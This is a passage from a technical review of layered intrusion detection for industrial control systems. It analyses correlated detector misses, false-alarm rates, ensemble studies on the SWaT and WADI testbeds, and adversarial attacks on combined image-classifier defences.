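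The authors give false alarm rates of 0.8% for the twin and 4.5% for the classifier, and multiply them to get a combined rate of 0.036%. At one window per second, that would be 31 false alarms a day. But the product is correct only if the two layers' false alarms are independent. The authors concede that both layers observe identical traffic, and expect the true rate to lie between 0.036% and 0.8%, the lower of the two separate rates. At 0.8%, there would be 691 false alarms a day.

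One reason to expect more than 31 false alarms a day is that the design feeds the twin's score into the classifier, where a high score favours the attack labels over the harmless one. When the twin wrongly gives harmless traffic a high score, the classifier becomes more likely to make the same mistake. If the classifier also flagged half of the twin's false alarms, the combined rate would be 0.4%, or 346 a day. The team could measure the combined rate by counting the harmless test windows that both layers flagged.

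The 4.5% is puzzling because the classifier mislabelled only about 0.11% of harmless windows in the team's test on one dataset. If that rate held in a hospital, the pair could raise at most 95 false alarms a day, however much their errors overlapped.

Haider and colleagues also write that later layers provide "backup coverage" when one component fails to detect an attack. But an alarm requires both the twin and the classifier to flag the attack, so neither can cover for the other's misses. The twin detects 95.2% of attacks and the classifier 98.7%. Together they miss at least the 4.8% that the twin misses, and up to 6.1% if they miss different attacks. The classifier alone would miss 1.3%.

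These two layers can give the hospital either backup coverage or very few false alarms, but not both. A rule that raises an alarm whenever either layer does would provide the backup and miss at most 1.3% of attacks, but its false alarm rate would be at least the classifier's 4.5%, or 3,888 false alarms a day.

### When attacks are rare

Even 31 false alarms a day can swamp the genuine ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged window belongs to an attack:

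P(attack | alarm) = aD / (aD + (1 − a)F),

where a is the share of all windows that belong to attacks, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate.

Suppose a hospital suffers one ten-minute attack a year. The attack takes up 600 of the year's 31.5 million windows, and a pair of layers that detects 94% of them flags 564. At a false alarm rate of 0.036%, the pair also flags about 11,350 harmless windows, so 4.7% of the flagged windows belong to the attack. At 0.8%, it flags about 252,000 harmless windows, and only 0.2% of the flagged windows belong to the attack.

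Bayes' rule also shows how much evidence a second alarm adds. A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by D/F, which for the twin is 0.952/0.008 = 119. An independent flag from the classifier would multiply the odds by a further 22. But if the classifier repeats all of the twin's false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds by about 1, so it adds almost no evidence of an attack.

As with SWaT, test data with a high share of attacks can make a system seem to perform better than it would in use. Haider and colleagues' system can divert suspicious traffic to a honeypot, a decoy that records what an attacker does. About half of the traffic it diverted was attack traffic. The component that decides what to divert was trained on equal numbers of attack and harmless windows. If the diverted traffic came from the same mixture, choosing windows at random would have done about as well. In a hospital,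 where nearly all traffic is harmless, attacks would make up a far smaller share of the diverted traffic.

### Why separately built detectors miss the same attacks

Software engineers met the problem of overlapping errors decades ago, when they tested whether programs written by separate teams from the same specification would fail independently. In the best-known test, which Littlewood, Popov and Strigini recount, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Systems that took a two-of-three vote were still about ten times as reliable on average as single versions, although some voting systems were less reliable than some single versions.

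Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, developed a model that explains such results. Its central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every team. Applied to detectors, the model starts from a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a detector built by a certain method misses attack x. If two teams use this method separately, their misses are independent for any one attack, and both detectors miss it with probability θ(x)². But the owner doesn't know which attack will come next, and so has to average over all of them:

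joint miss rate = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E is the average over attacks, so (E[θ])² is the product of the two detectors' miss rates. Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. It is zero when all attacks are equally hard, positive otherwise, and large when some attacks are much harder than others. Two detectors that work independently therefore don't miss attacks independently unless all attacks are equally hard.

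Suppose that 80% of attacks are fast and 20% are slow, and that detectors of type A miss 2% of the fast ones and 42% of the slow ones. Each then misses 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10% of all attacks. Two such detectors both miss

0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 0.0356,

or 3.56% of attacks, whereas independence would give 1%. The variance accounts for the other 2.56 percentage points.

This happens because an attack that one detector misses is more likely to be slow. Slow attacks make up only 20% of all attacks but 84% of those that one type-A detector misses. Another type-A detector is also bad at detecting slow attacks, so it misses 35.6% of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 10% of all attacks.

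Further detectors of the same type help even less. A third detector reduces the joint miss rate to 1.48%. Nearly all the attacks that all three miss are slow, so each additional detector will miss about 42% of them. Under the any-alarm rule, it may also add all of its own false alarms to the total.

The gap can be even wider when failures are rare. In a small worked example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs on average, and a pair fails together on 0.37%, about 110 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently.

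### A partner with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A to detect also tend to be hard for B. If they tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair misses fewer attacks than it would if the two layers' misses were independent.

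Suppose a type-B detector misses 12% of fast attacks and 2% of slow ones. Like type A, it misses 10% of all attacks. Together, one detector of each type misses

0.8 × 0.02 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0036,

or 0.36% of attacks. That is about a tenth of what two type-A detectors miss, although every detector involved has the same overall score.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this reasoning to intrusion detection and warn that the two best detectors don't necessarily make the best pair. Suppose type C misses 60% of fast attacks but only 10% of slow ones. It misses half of all attacks, five times as many as type A. Yet A and C together miss only 1.8%, about half as many as two type-A detectors. Different weaknesses don't always compensate for poor performance, however. If type C missed 90% of fast attacks and 40% of slow ones, the pair would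 miss 4.8%, and a second type-A detector would be the better choice.

Littlewood and Strigini call the best form of this strategy "tailored diversity", in which each layer should be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. This requires knowing the miss rates for each type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that most published tests gave only averages.

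Using different measurements doesn't guarantee a low covariance. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) consider a reactor protection system in which one channel measures temperature and another pressure. They conclude that such channels will probably still tend to fail together, because situations that are hard for one channel's designers may be hard for the other's. In a water plant, a residual test and a learned model that predicts from recent readings can both miss a slow drift, although they work quite differently.

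The way programs are developed can make their failures overlap. Salako and Strigini note in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (2013) that teams rarely work in complete isolation, because they receive the same corrections to the specification and may use the same reference books. But complete isolation isn't always best, since a shared correction can remove a fault from both programs. Similarly, if two detectors are trained on the same recordings, correcting a wrong label may improve both, but both may miss a kind of attack that never appears in the recordings. To measure the covariance for real detectors, researchers have to count their shared misses, for example on the attacks recorded in SWaT.

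### When the attacker chooses the type of attack

All these averages depend on a mix of 80% fast and 20% slow attacks. The owner can't know which attack will come next or when, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilities apply to attacks, though security specialists often object that attackers choose deliberately. Engineers once made a similar objection about software, because its faults are "systematic", meaning that a program that fails on an input will always fail on it. But nobody knows when that input will arrive, so the timing of the failures is still uncertain.

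Probability in this sense is a degree of belief, and the evidence for it varies with the type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini think vandalism by large crowds leaves enough data for forecasts, but one-off attacks by hostile governments leave almost none. They value the method mainly for comparing designs and for exposing the assumptions behind a claim that a system is secure enough.

Their reply justifies using probabilities, but not any particular mix of attacks. An attacker who discovers that slow attacks succeed more often will stop using fast ones. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge that attackers control the mix, which is another reason to measure each type separately. The table uses the any-alarm rule and compares the 80/20 mix with an attacker who always uses the type of attack the stack misses most often.

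| Detectors | Attacks missed, 80/20 mix | Attacks missed, attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One of type A | 10% | 42% |
| One of type B | 10% | 12% |
| Two of type A | 3.56% | 17.6% |
| Two of type B | 1.16% | 1.44% |
| One of each | 0.36% | 0.84% |

Type-A and type-B detectors have the same average score, but type A is far weaker against an attacker who can choose the speed of the attack. Adding a second type-A detector more than halves the attacker's success rate, but slow attacks still get through more than one time in six. With one detector of each type, few attacks succeed at either speed.

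These figures still rely on the detectors' misses being independent within each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini also give an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption: for each type, the pair misses no more attacks than its better detector does. For A and B together, the limit is 2% for both fast and slow attacks, and therefore 2% overall. For two type-A detectors, the limit is 10%. But an attacker who finds an attack that both detectors miss may be able to repeat it successfully every time, and an adaptive attacker will search for one.

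The attacker's methods also determine how much extra copies help. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root name servers, which are at the top of the internet's address system. If an intruder has to guess a separate password for each, 13 servers take 13 times the effort of one. If all of them have the same back door, the extra servers add almost no protection. And if corrupting one server can subvert the others, extra servers give the intruder more places to start.

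Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled this dependence for protection systems with two different channels, either of which can act alone. Synchronised attacks on both channels could make the system more than ten times less reliable than independent attacks would.

Extra channels can also protect one property while weakening another. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, studied an electric motor whose controller receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a two-of-three vote. An attacker has to break two channels to forge a reading that wins the vote, but only one to read the data. Suppose each encryption product has a 10% chance of containing a flaw known to the attacker. If all three channels use the same product, the attacker has a 10% chance of being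 able to both forge readings and read the data. With three unrelated products, the chance of forging falls to 2.8%, but the chance of reading rises to 27.1%. The better choice therefore depends on whether the plant's operator is more concerned with preventing sabotage or keeping the data secret.

### Protection layers and common causes

Safety engineers also multiply failure rates, but they have rules about when this is allowed. In December 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the vapour exploded. British regulators later asked owners of similar depots to submit a layer of protection analysis. This method multiplies the frequency of an event that could start an accident by each layer's probability of failing when needed. Suppose the water tank's level control fails once in ten years, the high-level alarm fails one time in ten, and the float switch fails one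 time in a hundred. The analysis predicts one overflow in 10,000 years.

*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the 2009 report of Britain's Process Safety Leadership Group, bars a layer that stops an overflow from relying on valves or pumps that belong to another layer, and allows analysts to claim each reduction in risk only once. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, add that analysts cannot credit an alarm if the accident starts with the failure of the gauge it relies on. If the water tank's alarm relies on the level sensor whose failure starts the overflow, the predicted rate becomes one overflow in 1,000 years. If the cause is a jammed valve that the float switch also needs, analysts cannot credit the float switch either.

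Chambers and Pearson also found that two databases may give the same failure rate for a component only because the figure in one was copied from the other, so their agreement does not confirm the rate. Analysts also may not split a control system into parts to claim a lower failure rate for it. In Chambers and Pearson's example, a sensor, a logic unit and a valve each fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, but the system fails if any of them does. Their rates add up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the lowest rate that the rules allow analysts to claim for an ordinary control system.

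Where some dependence remains, reliability engineers often describe it with a beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its twin. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose the tank has two identical float switches, and each fails one time in a hundred. If their failures were independent, both would fail together 0.01% of the time. But if 10% of each switch's failures have a shared cause, such as dirt or a wiring mistake (β = 10%), the joint failure probability is 0.1% + 0.008% = 0.108%, nearly eleven times as high. Adding a third identical switch would reduce it only to about 0.1%, because the shared cause would disable that switch too.

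By this formula, the two type-A detectors have a β of about 31%. The overlap comes entirely from the difficulty of detecting slow attacks, not from shared equipment, so an inspector who checks only for shared valves, sensors and operators would approve the pair as independent. The formula also can't describe the pair of A and B, because their joint miss rate is lower than it would be if their misses were independent.

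Engineers usually estimate β for accidental causes such as dirt, heat and faulty maintenance. An intruder who can reach a cabinet that both switches are wired through can disable them together, so a β based on accidents probably understates how often both would fail during an attack.

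## How often different detectors miss the same attack

In *One IDS is not Enough! Exploring Ensemble Learning for Industrial Intrusion Detection* (2023), Wolsing, Kus and colleagues ran eight detectors on SWaT and WADI and counted their shared misses. Earlier studies had mostly combined classifiers trained on labelled attacks, and typically gained about one point of F1. One of these studies started with a classifier that already scored 99.58, so there was almost nothing to gain. Wolsing and colleagues knew of no comparable work on detectors that learn only from normal operation.

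### Eight detectors, 36 attacks

All eight detectors monitor the plant's readings rather than the traffic that carries them. Their results on SWaT were:

| Detector | What sets it off | Attacks found, of 36 | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | A broken rule, such as "if the level rises, the inlet valve is open" | 30 | 217 | 38.6 |
| Seq2SeqNN | Readings that differ from a neural network's predictions | 26 | 37 | 44.9 |
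| Gradient | A value that changes too fast | 25 | 64 | 9.2 |
| MinMax | A value far outside its usual range | 23 | 9 | 55.6 |
| TABOR | An unusual sequence or timing of process states | 19 | 28 | 27.3 |
| PASAD | A signal that loses its regular pattern | 16 | 14 | 7.5 |
| Steadytime | A value that stays constant for too long or too short a time | 14 | 4 | 44.0 |
| Histogram | An unusual mix of values within a time window | 13 | 0 | 34.9 |

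An attack counts as found if any alarm overlaps it, even briefly. An unbroken alarm that overlaps no attack counts as one false alarm, however long it lasts. The F1 score here runs from 0 to 100 and is "time-aware", meaning it measures how closely alarms coincide with attacks without letting one long attack outweigh several short ones.

Invariant found the most attacks, but some of its successes were probably luck. SWaT's test recording lasts about 125 hours, and attacks fill about 12% of it. Invariant raised 217 false alarms in the rest, or roughly one every 30 minutes. If those alarms came at random, a 15-minute attack would have a 39% chance of coinciding with one. When the team discarded every Invariant alarm that lasted ten seconds or less, its false alarms fell to 10 and the attacks it found fell from 30 to 13.

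### Alarm rules and alarm timing

Wolsing and colleagues then used simple rules to combine the eight detectors' alarms at each second of the recording, once with the original alarms and once after cleaning up their timing.

| Rule | Attacks found | False alarms | F1 | Found after clean-up | False alarms after clean-up | F1 after clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-alarm | 33 | 160 | 26.4 | 32 | 40 | 26.6 |
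| At least two | 30 | 68 | 41.6 | 29 | 15 | 46.2 |
| At least three | 26 | 60 | 44.9 | 25 | 7 | 51.1 |
| Majority (at least four) | 17 | 34 | 48.5 | 16 | 6 | 48.9 |
| At least five | 14 | 16 | 36.4 | 13 | 5 | 42.8 |
| All-alarm | 4 | 0 | 5.6 | 4 | 0 | 7.4 |
| MinMax alone | 23 | 9 | 55.6 | 24 | 1 | 52.0 |

No simple rule matched the F1 score of MinMax, which only checks whether each value stays within a widened version of its training range. Before the clean-up, the majority rule did worse than MinMax alone on every measure, finding six fewer attacks and raising 25 more false alarms.

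The any-alarm rule seems to have produced fewer false alarms than Invariant alone, 160 against 217, because each unbroken alarm is counted once. When a long alarm from one detector covers several short ones from another, they count as one, and if the long alarm overlaps an attack, none of them counts as false. Adding a detector under this rule cannot reduce the total time operators spend under a false alarm.

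Timing explains part of the majority rule's poor result. On average, 4.6 of the eight detectors responded to each attack at some point, but four or more were in alarm at the same second in only 17 attacks. Gradient, for example, reacts to the jumps at the start and end of an attack, while MinMax often reacts late, once a value has drifted out of range. Two detectors can therefore both find an attack without producing the overlapping alarms that a vote requires.

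To correct for this, the team extended every MinMax and Gradient alarm by one minute, dropped Invariant alarms of up to ten seconds, and dropped one-second TABOR alarms. The any-alarm rule's false alarms fell from 160 to 40, but it detected one fewer attack. The at-least-three rule improved most, with false alarms falling from 60 to 7. Even so, it detected only one more attack than MinMax alone and raised six more false alarms.

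The team designed these corrections after inspecting alarms from the same attacks it then used to test them, so they might help less at a new plant. Waiting ten seconds to confirm an Invariant alarm also leaves less time to respond, though this matters little for a tank that takes 500 seconds to overflow.

### Three attacks that all eight missed

If the eight detectors' misses were independent, the chance that an attack escapes all of them would be

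6/36 × 10/36 × 11/36 × 13/36 × 17/36 × 20/36 × 22/36 × 23/36 ≈ 0.0005.

For 36 attacks, that comes to about 0.02 missed attacks. The actual number was three, roughly 160 times as many. Wolsing and colleagues published the counts but not this calculation or comparison.

The same overlap appears in the six attacks that Invariant missed, three of which all seven other detectors also missed. If their misses were independent, those seven would all miss the same attack only about 0.3% of the time. All eight detectors were in alarm simultaneously during four of the 36 attacks, although if detections were independent, all eight would be expected to detect only about 0.3 of the 36. Some attacks were easy for every method and others were hard for every method. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such differences in difficulty produce shared misses.

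Three misses in 36 attacks are too few to estimate the joint miss rate precisely. If the attacks were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 22%. Even the lower end is about 30 times the rate expected if the detectors missed attacks independently. But engineers chose the attacks to cover different parts of the plant, so the range doesn't apply to a real intruder's attacks.

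It also matters whether the three attacks affected the process. A detector that monitors the process can't be expected to notice a command that changes nothing, and missing it does no harm. Wolsing and colleagues don't identify the three attacks, but they released the detectors' alarms as *Artifact* (2023), so anyone with the SWaT recordings could identify them. The security company Kaspersky reports that its own detector missed 11 of 34 SWaT attacks and that nine of those 11 had minimal impact. Kaspersky was judging its own product, but its report makes it plausible that some shared misses were harmless attacks.

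Other evidence suggests less overlap in the attacks that detectors miss. Wolsing's dissertation, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research* (2026), extends the 2023 study and compares the published results of 12 more complex detectors. Several studies had described four of the 36 SWaT attacks as undetectable, but together the 12 detectors found all but one of the 36. At least two of the three attacks missed in the 2023 study must therefore have triggered some published detector, either because they left a real trace in the readings or by chance.

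If all three were harmless and should not count, the eight detectors together missed none of 33 attacks, which is compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 11%. Showing that the rate was as low as 0.05%, the rate expected if the detectors missed attacks independently, would take about 5,700 attacks with no shared miss.

### Weights tuned with hindsight

A vote need not give every detector the same influence. In a weighted vote, the stack raises an alarm when

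w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₈v₈ ≥ t,

where vᵢ is 1 if detector i is in alarm and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is its weight, and t is the threshold. Wolsing and colleagues had a computer search for the weights and threshold that gave the highest F1 on SWaT. The result found 29 attacks with 11 false alarms and scored 66.7, eleven points above MinMax.

MinMax received a weight of 0.99, equal to the threshold, so it could trigger the stack alone. PASAD's weight was −0.91, so its alarms counted as evidence against an attack. These alarms often continued long after an attack had ended or occurred when there was no attack, and the search used them to cancel other detectors' false alarms. An attacker who could trigger PASAD might be able to suppress a genuine alarm in the same way.

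The search tuned nine numbers on the same 36 attacks used to measure the result. A plant owner can't do this before being attacked, so 66.7 is what a weighted vote might achieve under ideal conditions. To test how much of the gain carries over to a different plant, the team tuned combinations on one plant and applied them to the other, retraining only the individual detectors. These tests used the cleaned-up alarms and included several learned combiners, such as a small neural network that takes the eight verdicts as input.

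| Combination | Attacks found | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tested on SWaT (36 attacks)** | | | |
| Weights tuned on SWaT itself | 28 | 6 | 69.0 |
| Weights tuned on WADI | 18 | 11 | 46.6 |
| Neural network trained on WADI | 27 | 18 | 64.1 |
| At least three | 25 | 7 | 51.1 |
| **Tested on WADI (14 attacks)** | | | |
| Weights tuned on WADI itself | 11 | 2 | 72.5 |
| Weights tuned on SWaT | 10 | 2 | 60.8 |
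| Neural network trained on SWaT | 11 | 3 | 70.9 |
| At least two | 13 | 2 | 37.2 |

The weights tuned on WADI did worse on SWaT than MinMax alone. The neural network transferred better in both directions, although on SWaT it raised three times as many false alarms as the weights tuned there. Both plants are water testbeds at the same research centre, so transferring from a water plant to a power grid would probably be harder.

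On WADI, the untrained at-least-two rule found more attacks than any learned combination in the comparison, with only two false alarms. Its F1 score is low because its alarms poorly matched when attacks began and ended, which would matter to a forensic investigator. An operator who mainly needs to know that the plant is under attack might prefer this rule, but would reject it if they judged it by F1 alone.

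### The 2026 repetition: nine detectors, four datasets

Wolsing repeated the comparison with a ninth detector, GeCo, and two more datasets, BATADAL and HAI. GeCo learns an equation that predicts each reading from the plant's previous state, and applies a cumulative-sum test to the prediction errors. BATADAL comes from the simulated water network described earlier, and HAI comes from a testbed that links a boiler, a turbine and a water-storage process to a simulated power grid.

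The work relied on IPAL, the Industrial Protocol Abstraction Layer, which translates the messages of different industrial protocols into one format so that the same detector can run on different plants. By June 2025, IPAL handled 12 protocols and included 20 detectors and 19 datasets. IPAL makes it much easier to count the attacks that multiple detectors miss, because researchers no longer have to adapt each detector to each dataset by hand.

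The table below compares GeCo alone with an any-alarm rule over all nine detectors. The last column is calculated from the nine separate miss rates, in the same way as for the eight detectors above.

| Dataset | Attacks | GeCo: found | GeCo: false alarms | Any of nine: found | Any of nine: false alarms | Missed by all nine | Predicted by independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 36 | 31 | 4 | 33 | 152 | 3 | 0.002 |
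| WADI | 14 | 11 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 1 | 0.009 |
| HAI | 50 | 45 | 8 | 46 | 62 | 4 | 0.012 |
| BATADAL | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 | 564 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 114 | 101 | 12 | 106 | 791 | 8 | 0.02 |

GeCo was the strongest detector overall, but adding it to the other eight left the number of SWaT attacks found by at least one detector at 33. Adding the other eight to GeCo caught five more attacks and raised the number of false alarms from 12 to 791. Some of those five may not be real gains. Invariant found two of them on SWaT, where it also raised 185 false alarms. Other detectors flagged one WADI attack only at its end, while the plant was settling.

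The weighted vote, again tuned on the test attacks, found 103 of the 114 attacks with six false alarms. Even with this tuning, the combination of nine detectors found only two more attacks than the best single detector, though it also halved the false alarms. Wolsing helped develop GeCo and set two of its parameters separately for each dataset, so a plant owner without attack data might not get such good results from it.

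By the counts in Wolsing's tables, GeCo missed five of the 36 attacks on SWaT. MinMax, Gradient, Steadytime and Histogram together missed nine (25%), including all five that GeCo missed, so their conditional miss rate after GeCo was 100%. If the two sets of misses were unrelated, all five would be among the nine about once in 3,000 times. Steadytime and Histogram both monitor only signals with a few distinct values, such as the state of a valve. On HAI, they had identical scores on every measure, which suggests that they raised the same alarms and that using both probably added nothing over using one.

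Combinations transferred better between the water plants when they included GeCo. A logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) trained on SWaT found 12 of WADI's 14 attacks with no false alarms, compared with 11 for GeCo alone. When trained on WADI and tested on SWaT, it only matched GeCo, with 31 attacks found and four false alarms. The timing clean-up was designed for readings taken every second. On BATADAL, which has one reading per hour, it lowered the F1 of the at-least-three rule from 65.7 to 51.2.

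### Overlap among security products

Researchers have been measuring overlap for longer in ordinary computer security. In *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, Algaith (2019) studied antivirus products, intrusion detectors for web applications, and tools that search program code for weaknesses. She examined all 36 pairs of nine intrusion detector deployments. Pairing detectors that worked in different ways considerably increased the number of attacks detected and raised false alarms by less. These results are better than those from the water plants, perhaps because the paired detectors examined different evidence.

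Algaith also tested "optimal adjudication", which chooses the response to each pattern of verdicts so as to minimise the total loss. For every pattern, such as "A and C in alarm, B silent", the stack raises an alarm if

P(attack | pattern) × cost of a miss > P(no attack | pattern) × cost of a false alarm.

This reduced losses substantially compared with any-alarm, all-alarm and majority rules, but the defender has to know how often each pattern of alarms occurs during attacks. Eight detectors can produce 256 patterns, and SWaT's 36 attacks are far too few to estimate how often each one occurs.

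*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of intrusion on individual computers, shows how much the unit of counting matters. It compared detectors that judge files and processes with detectors that judge the interactions between them. When the scores of one detector of each kind were plotted, no malicious item scored high on both. A rule that required both detectors to raise an alarm would have caught none of these items. A rule that accepted an alarm from either looks ideal if false alarms are ignored, but the first detector produced more than 90,000 of them on one dataset.

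Yang and colleagues therefore combined the scores before deciding on an alarm. On average, their system correctly flagged 24.8 malicious items per dataset, with 6.2 false alarms. The next best method correctly flagged 7.2, with 136.5 false alarms. The gain in whole attacks detected was much smaller, at 13 of 14 compared with 12. Two detectors can flag almost entirely different traces and still detect nearly the same intrusions. The extra traces are valuable to an investigator, but they may make little difference to a plant that needs one timely alarm.

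### Detectors that use different information

Wolsing's nine detectors all take their input from the same sensors. *Multilayer Data-Driven Cyber-Attack Detection System for Industrial Control Systems* (Zhang, Kodituwakku and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that also uses network traffic and data from the computers. On a testbed, classifiers using the network and computer data detected floods and interception of traffic with few misses or false alarms. A separate model of the process covered false readings and altered commands from an insider, which might leave no trace in the other data. It detected harmful attacks before they had serious consequences. The layers are designed to complement each other, as detectors of types A and B do, but five kinds of attack are too few to establish how often all the layers would fail together.

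Wolsing's tests on a simulated ship's radar show more clearly what a new source of information adds. Wolsing and colleagues tested four general-purpose detectors, which used fixed rules, packet timing, a neural network and Steadytime. These coped well with an attacker who could only insert messages, but mostly failed when the attacker could intercept and alter the radar image. The team then developed the detectors Image-Delta, which compares successive images after correcting for the ship's own movement, and Chart-Diff, which compares the image with the coastline on the ship's nautical charts.

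| Change to the radar image | Best of the four general detectors | Image-Delta | Chart-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 100% | 61% | 96% |
| Suddenly shifted, scaled or rotated | 7% | 100% | 81% |
| Slowly shifted, scaled or rotated | 2% | 31% | 84% |
| Altered in step with the ship's movement | 9% | 16% | 57% |
| Vessels added or removed | 7% | 7% | 2% |

None of the six detectors raised a false alarm in the runs without attacks. The charts helped most against slow changes, which Image-Delta often missed because each image differed so little from the one before. Altering the radar signal doesn't alter the chart, so Chart-Diff has an independent reference, like the float switch in the tank.

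The reference chart shows the coastline but not other ships, and the simulated attacker also falsified the radio broadcasts in which ships report their positions. Attacks that added or removed vessels therefore got past every detector more than nine times out of ten.

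## Attackers who know every layer

The detectors' shared misses on SWaT and WADI were accidental, but an attacker who knows the stack can look for such misses on purpose.

### One function, one search

However many layers a stack has, it takes in readings and gives one answer: alarm or no alarm. Suppose detector j computes a score gⱼ from the readings x and raises a flag when the score exceeds its threshold ηⱼ. Under the any-alarm rule, the stack raises an alarm when

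s(x) = max over j of (gⱼ(x) − ηⱼ) > 0.

If a purification model P comes first, the detectors score P(x) instead of x. If the rule requires two flags, the second-largest difference replaces the largest. The result is still a single function of the readings.

For a single detector, ud din and colleagues write the attacker's problem as causing the most harm while keeping the score at or below the threshold. The same statement covers a whole stack:

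maximise harm(x), subject to s(x) ≤ 0.

Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks let only one in a thousand through, but that figure assumes attacks chosen without regard to the layers. An attacker who knows the layers looks for an attack that gets past all three, so treating them as separate hurdles underestimates the risk.

Each added detector puts another constraint on that search. If the other thresholds stay the same, a new constraint can't increase the worst undetected harm, but it may not reduce it. The water tank's single-residual test, stricter chi-squared test and cumulative-sum test, each used alone, let the hidden level rise by 1, 0.88 and 0.2 mm per second respectively. Together they allow 0.2 mm per second, the same as the cumulative-sum test alone.

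*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind, the "attack margin", which is the relative reduction in the worst stealthy attack's impact from adding a conservation law to the detector. For the tank, adding the cumulative-sum test to the chi-squared test gives a margin of 77%, but adding the chi-squared test second gives a margin of zero.

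In practice, the other thresholds often change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the classifier's scores change suspiciously. In an early adaptive test, it caught 17% of the attacks with one source of noise but only 10% with ten, because each check had to be more lenient to keep the false alarm rate constant. An improved attack then got past both versions every time.

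### Three combined defences from 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences add up to a strong one. They used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence. They measured how much an image had to change to fool a single part of the combination and then the whole, calculating the change as the square root of the summed squared changes to the image's pixels.

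The first defence, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's outputs on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. The second combines a general classifier with specialist classifiers that each cover only some of the classes. The third, built by He and colleagues, combines three detectors that different teams had designed separately, and raises an alarm if any of them does.

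| Defence | Images | Change needed, no defence | Strongest part alone | Whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 3.65 | Not reported | 3.87 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | Slightly below 0.18 | 0.18 |

The attacks succeeded against every combination. Some parts made the attacker's work harder. For example, reducing the number of colours nearly tripled the change an attacker had to make to an MNIST image. But combining the parts worked little better than using the best one alone. He and colleagues state this for the three detectors but give no figure for the strongest one.

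On CIFAR-10, the whole squeezing defence appears weaker than one of its parts. The most likely explanation is that the search against that part missed easier attacks, since an image that passes the combined check must fool nearly the same classifier. Such figures show that an attack of a certain size exists, but a better search may find a smaller one.

The team also tested whether attacks on one detector fooled the others. Of the attacks designed against the detector by Gong and colleagues, 96% also got past the one by Feinman and colleagues, and 43% got past the one by Metzen and colleagues. These percentages are conditional miss rates, so adding Metzen's detector to Gong's would have stopped more than half of the attacks, while adding Feinman's would have stopped almost none. But the gain from Metzen's detector depended on the attacker ignoring it. When the search for attacks took all three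 detectors into account, it found attacks that got past them all.

### Athena: 72 defences instead of three

Meng, Su and colleagues, in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong*, replied that the 2017 study had combined too few defences. Their system, Athena, uses 72 classifiers for MNIST. Each first alters the image in its own way, for example by rotating, shifting or compressing it. The idea is that a manipulation that survives one alteration may not survive another. (The paper puts the number of defences in the earlier combinations at less than three, but the specialist system had 21 networks, although they were all of similar design.)

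Athena did well against static attackers. One strong attack reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 11%, while Athena's combinations stayed above 75%. The paper's opening charts show even better results, but they assume an ideal rule that is correct whenever any of the classifiers is. Like ROLDEF's choice of autoencoder, this rule would require knowing the answer in advance.

Meng and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew all 72 classifiers and the voting rule, and accuracy fell from 99.44% to 6%. In the system's defence, they pointed out that producing one image for this attack took about ten minutes, 290 times as long as usual, and that the changes were so large that a separate detector caught 89.8% of the images.

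Neither argument settles the matter. The attack wasn't designed to get past that detector, so the 89.8% applies to a static attack on the final layer. The attack also fooled the classifiers one after another, adding a coarse change for each, instead of searching for one change that would alter the result of the vote. This probably explains why it was slow and its changes were large. When the team allowed only small changes, the vote stayed above 90% accuracy, but the attack was weak, so this is little evidence of how the vote would perform against a better one.

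The revised paper, *ATHENA* (2020), adds a harder image collection and makes weaker claims. It reports that, against an attacker with full knowledge, the defended model's error rate was 10% to 20% lower than the undefended model's, except on the set with the weakest manipulations, where the defence made no difference. Crafting an attack took five times as long as usual.

### Tests that were too gentle

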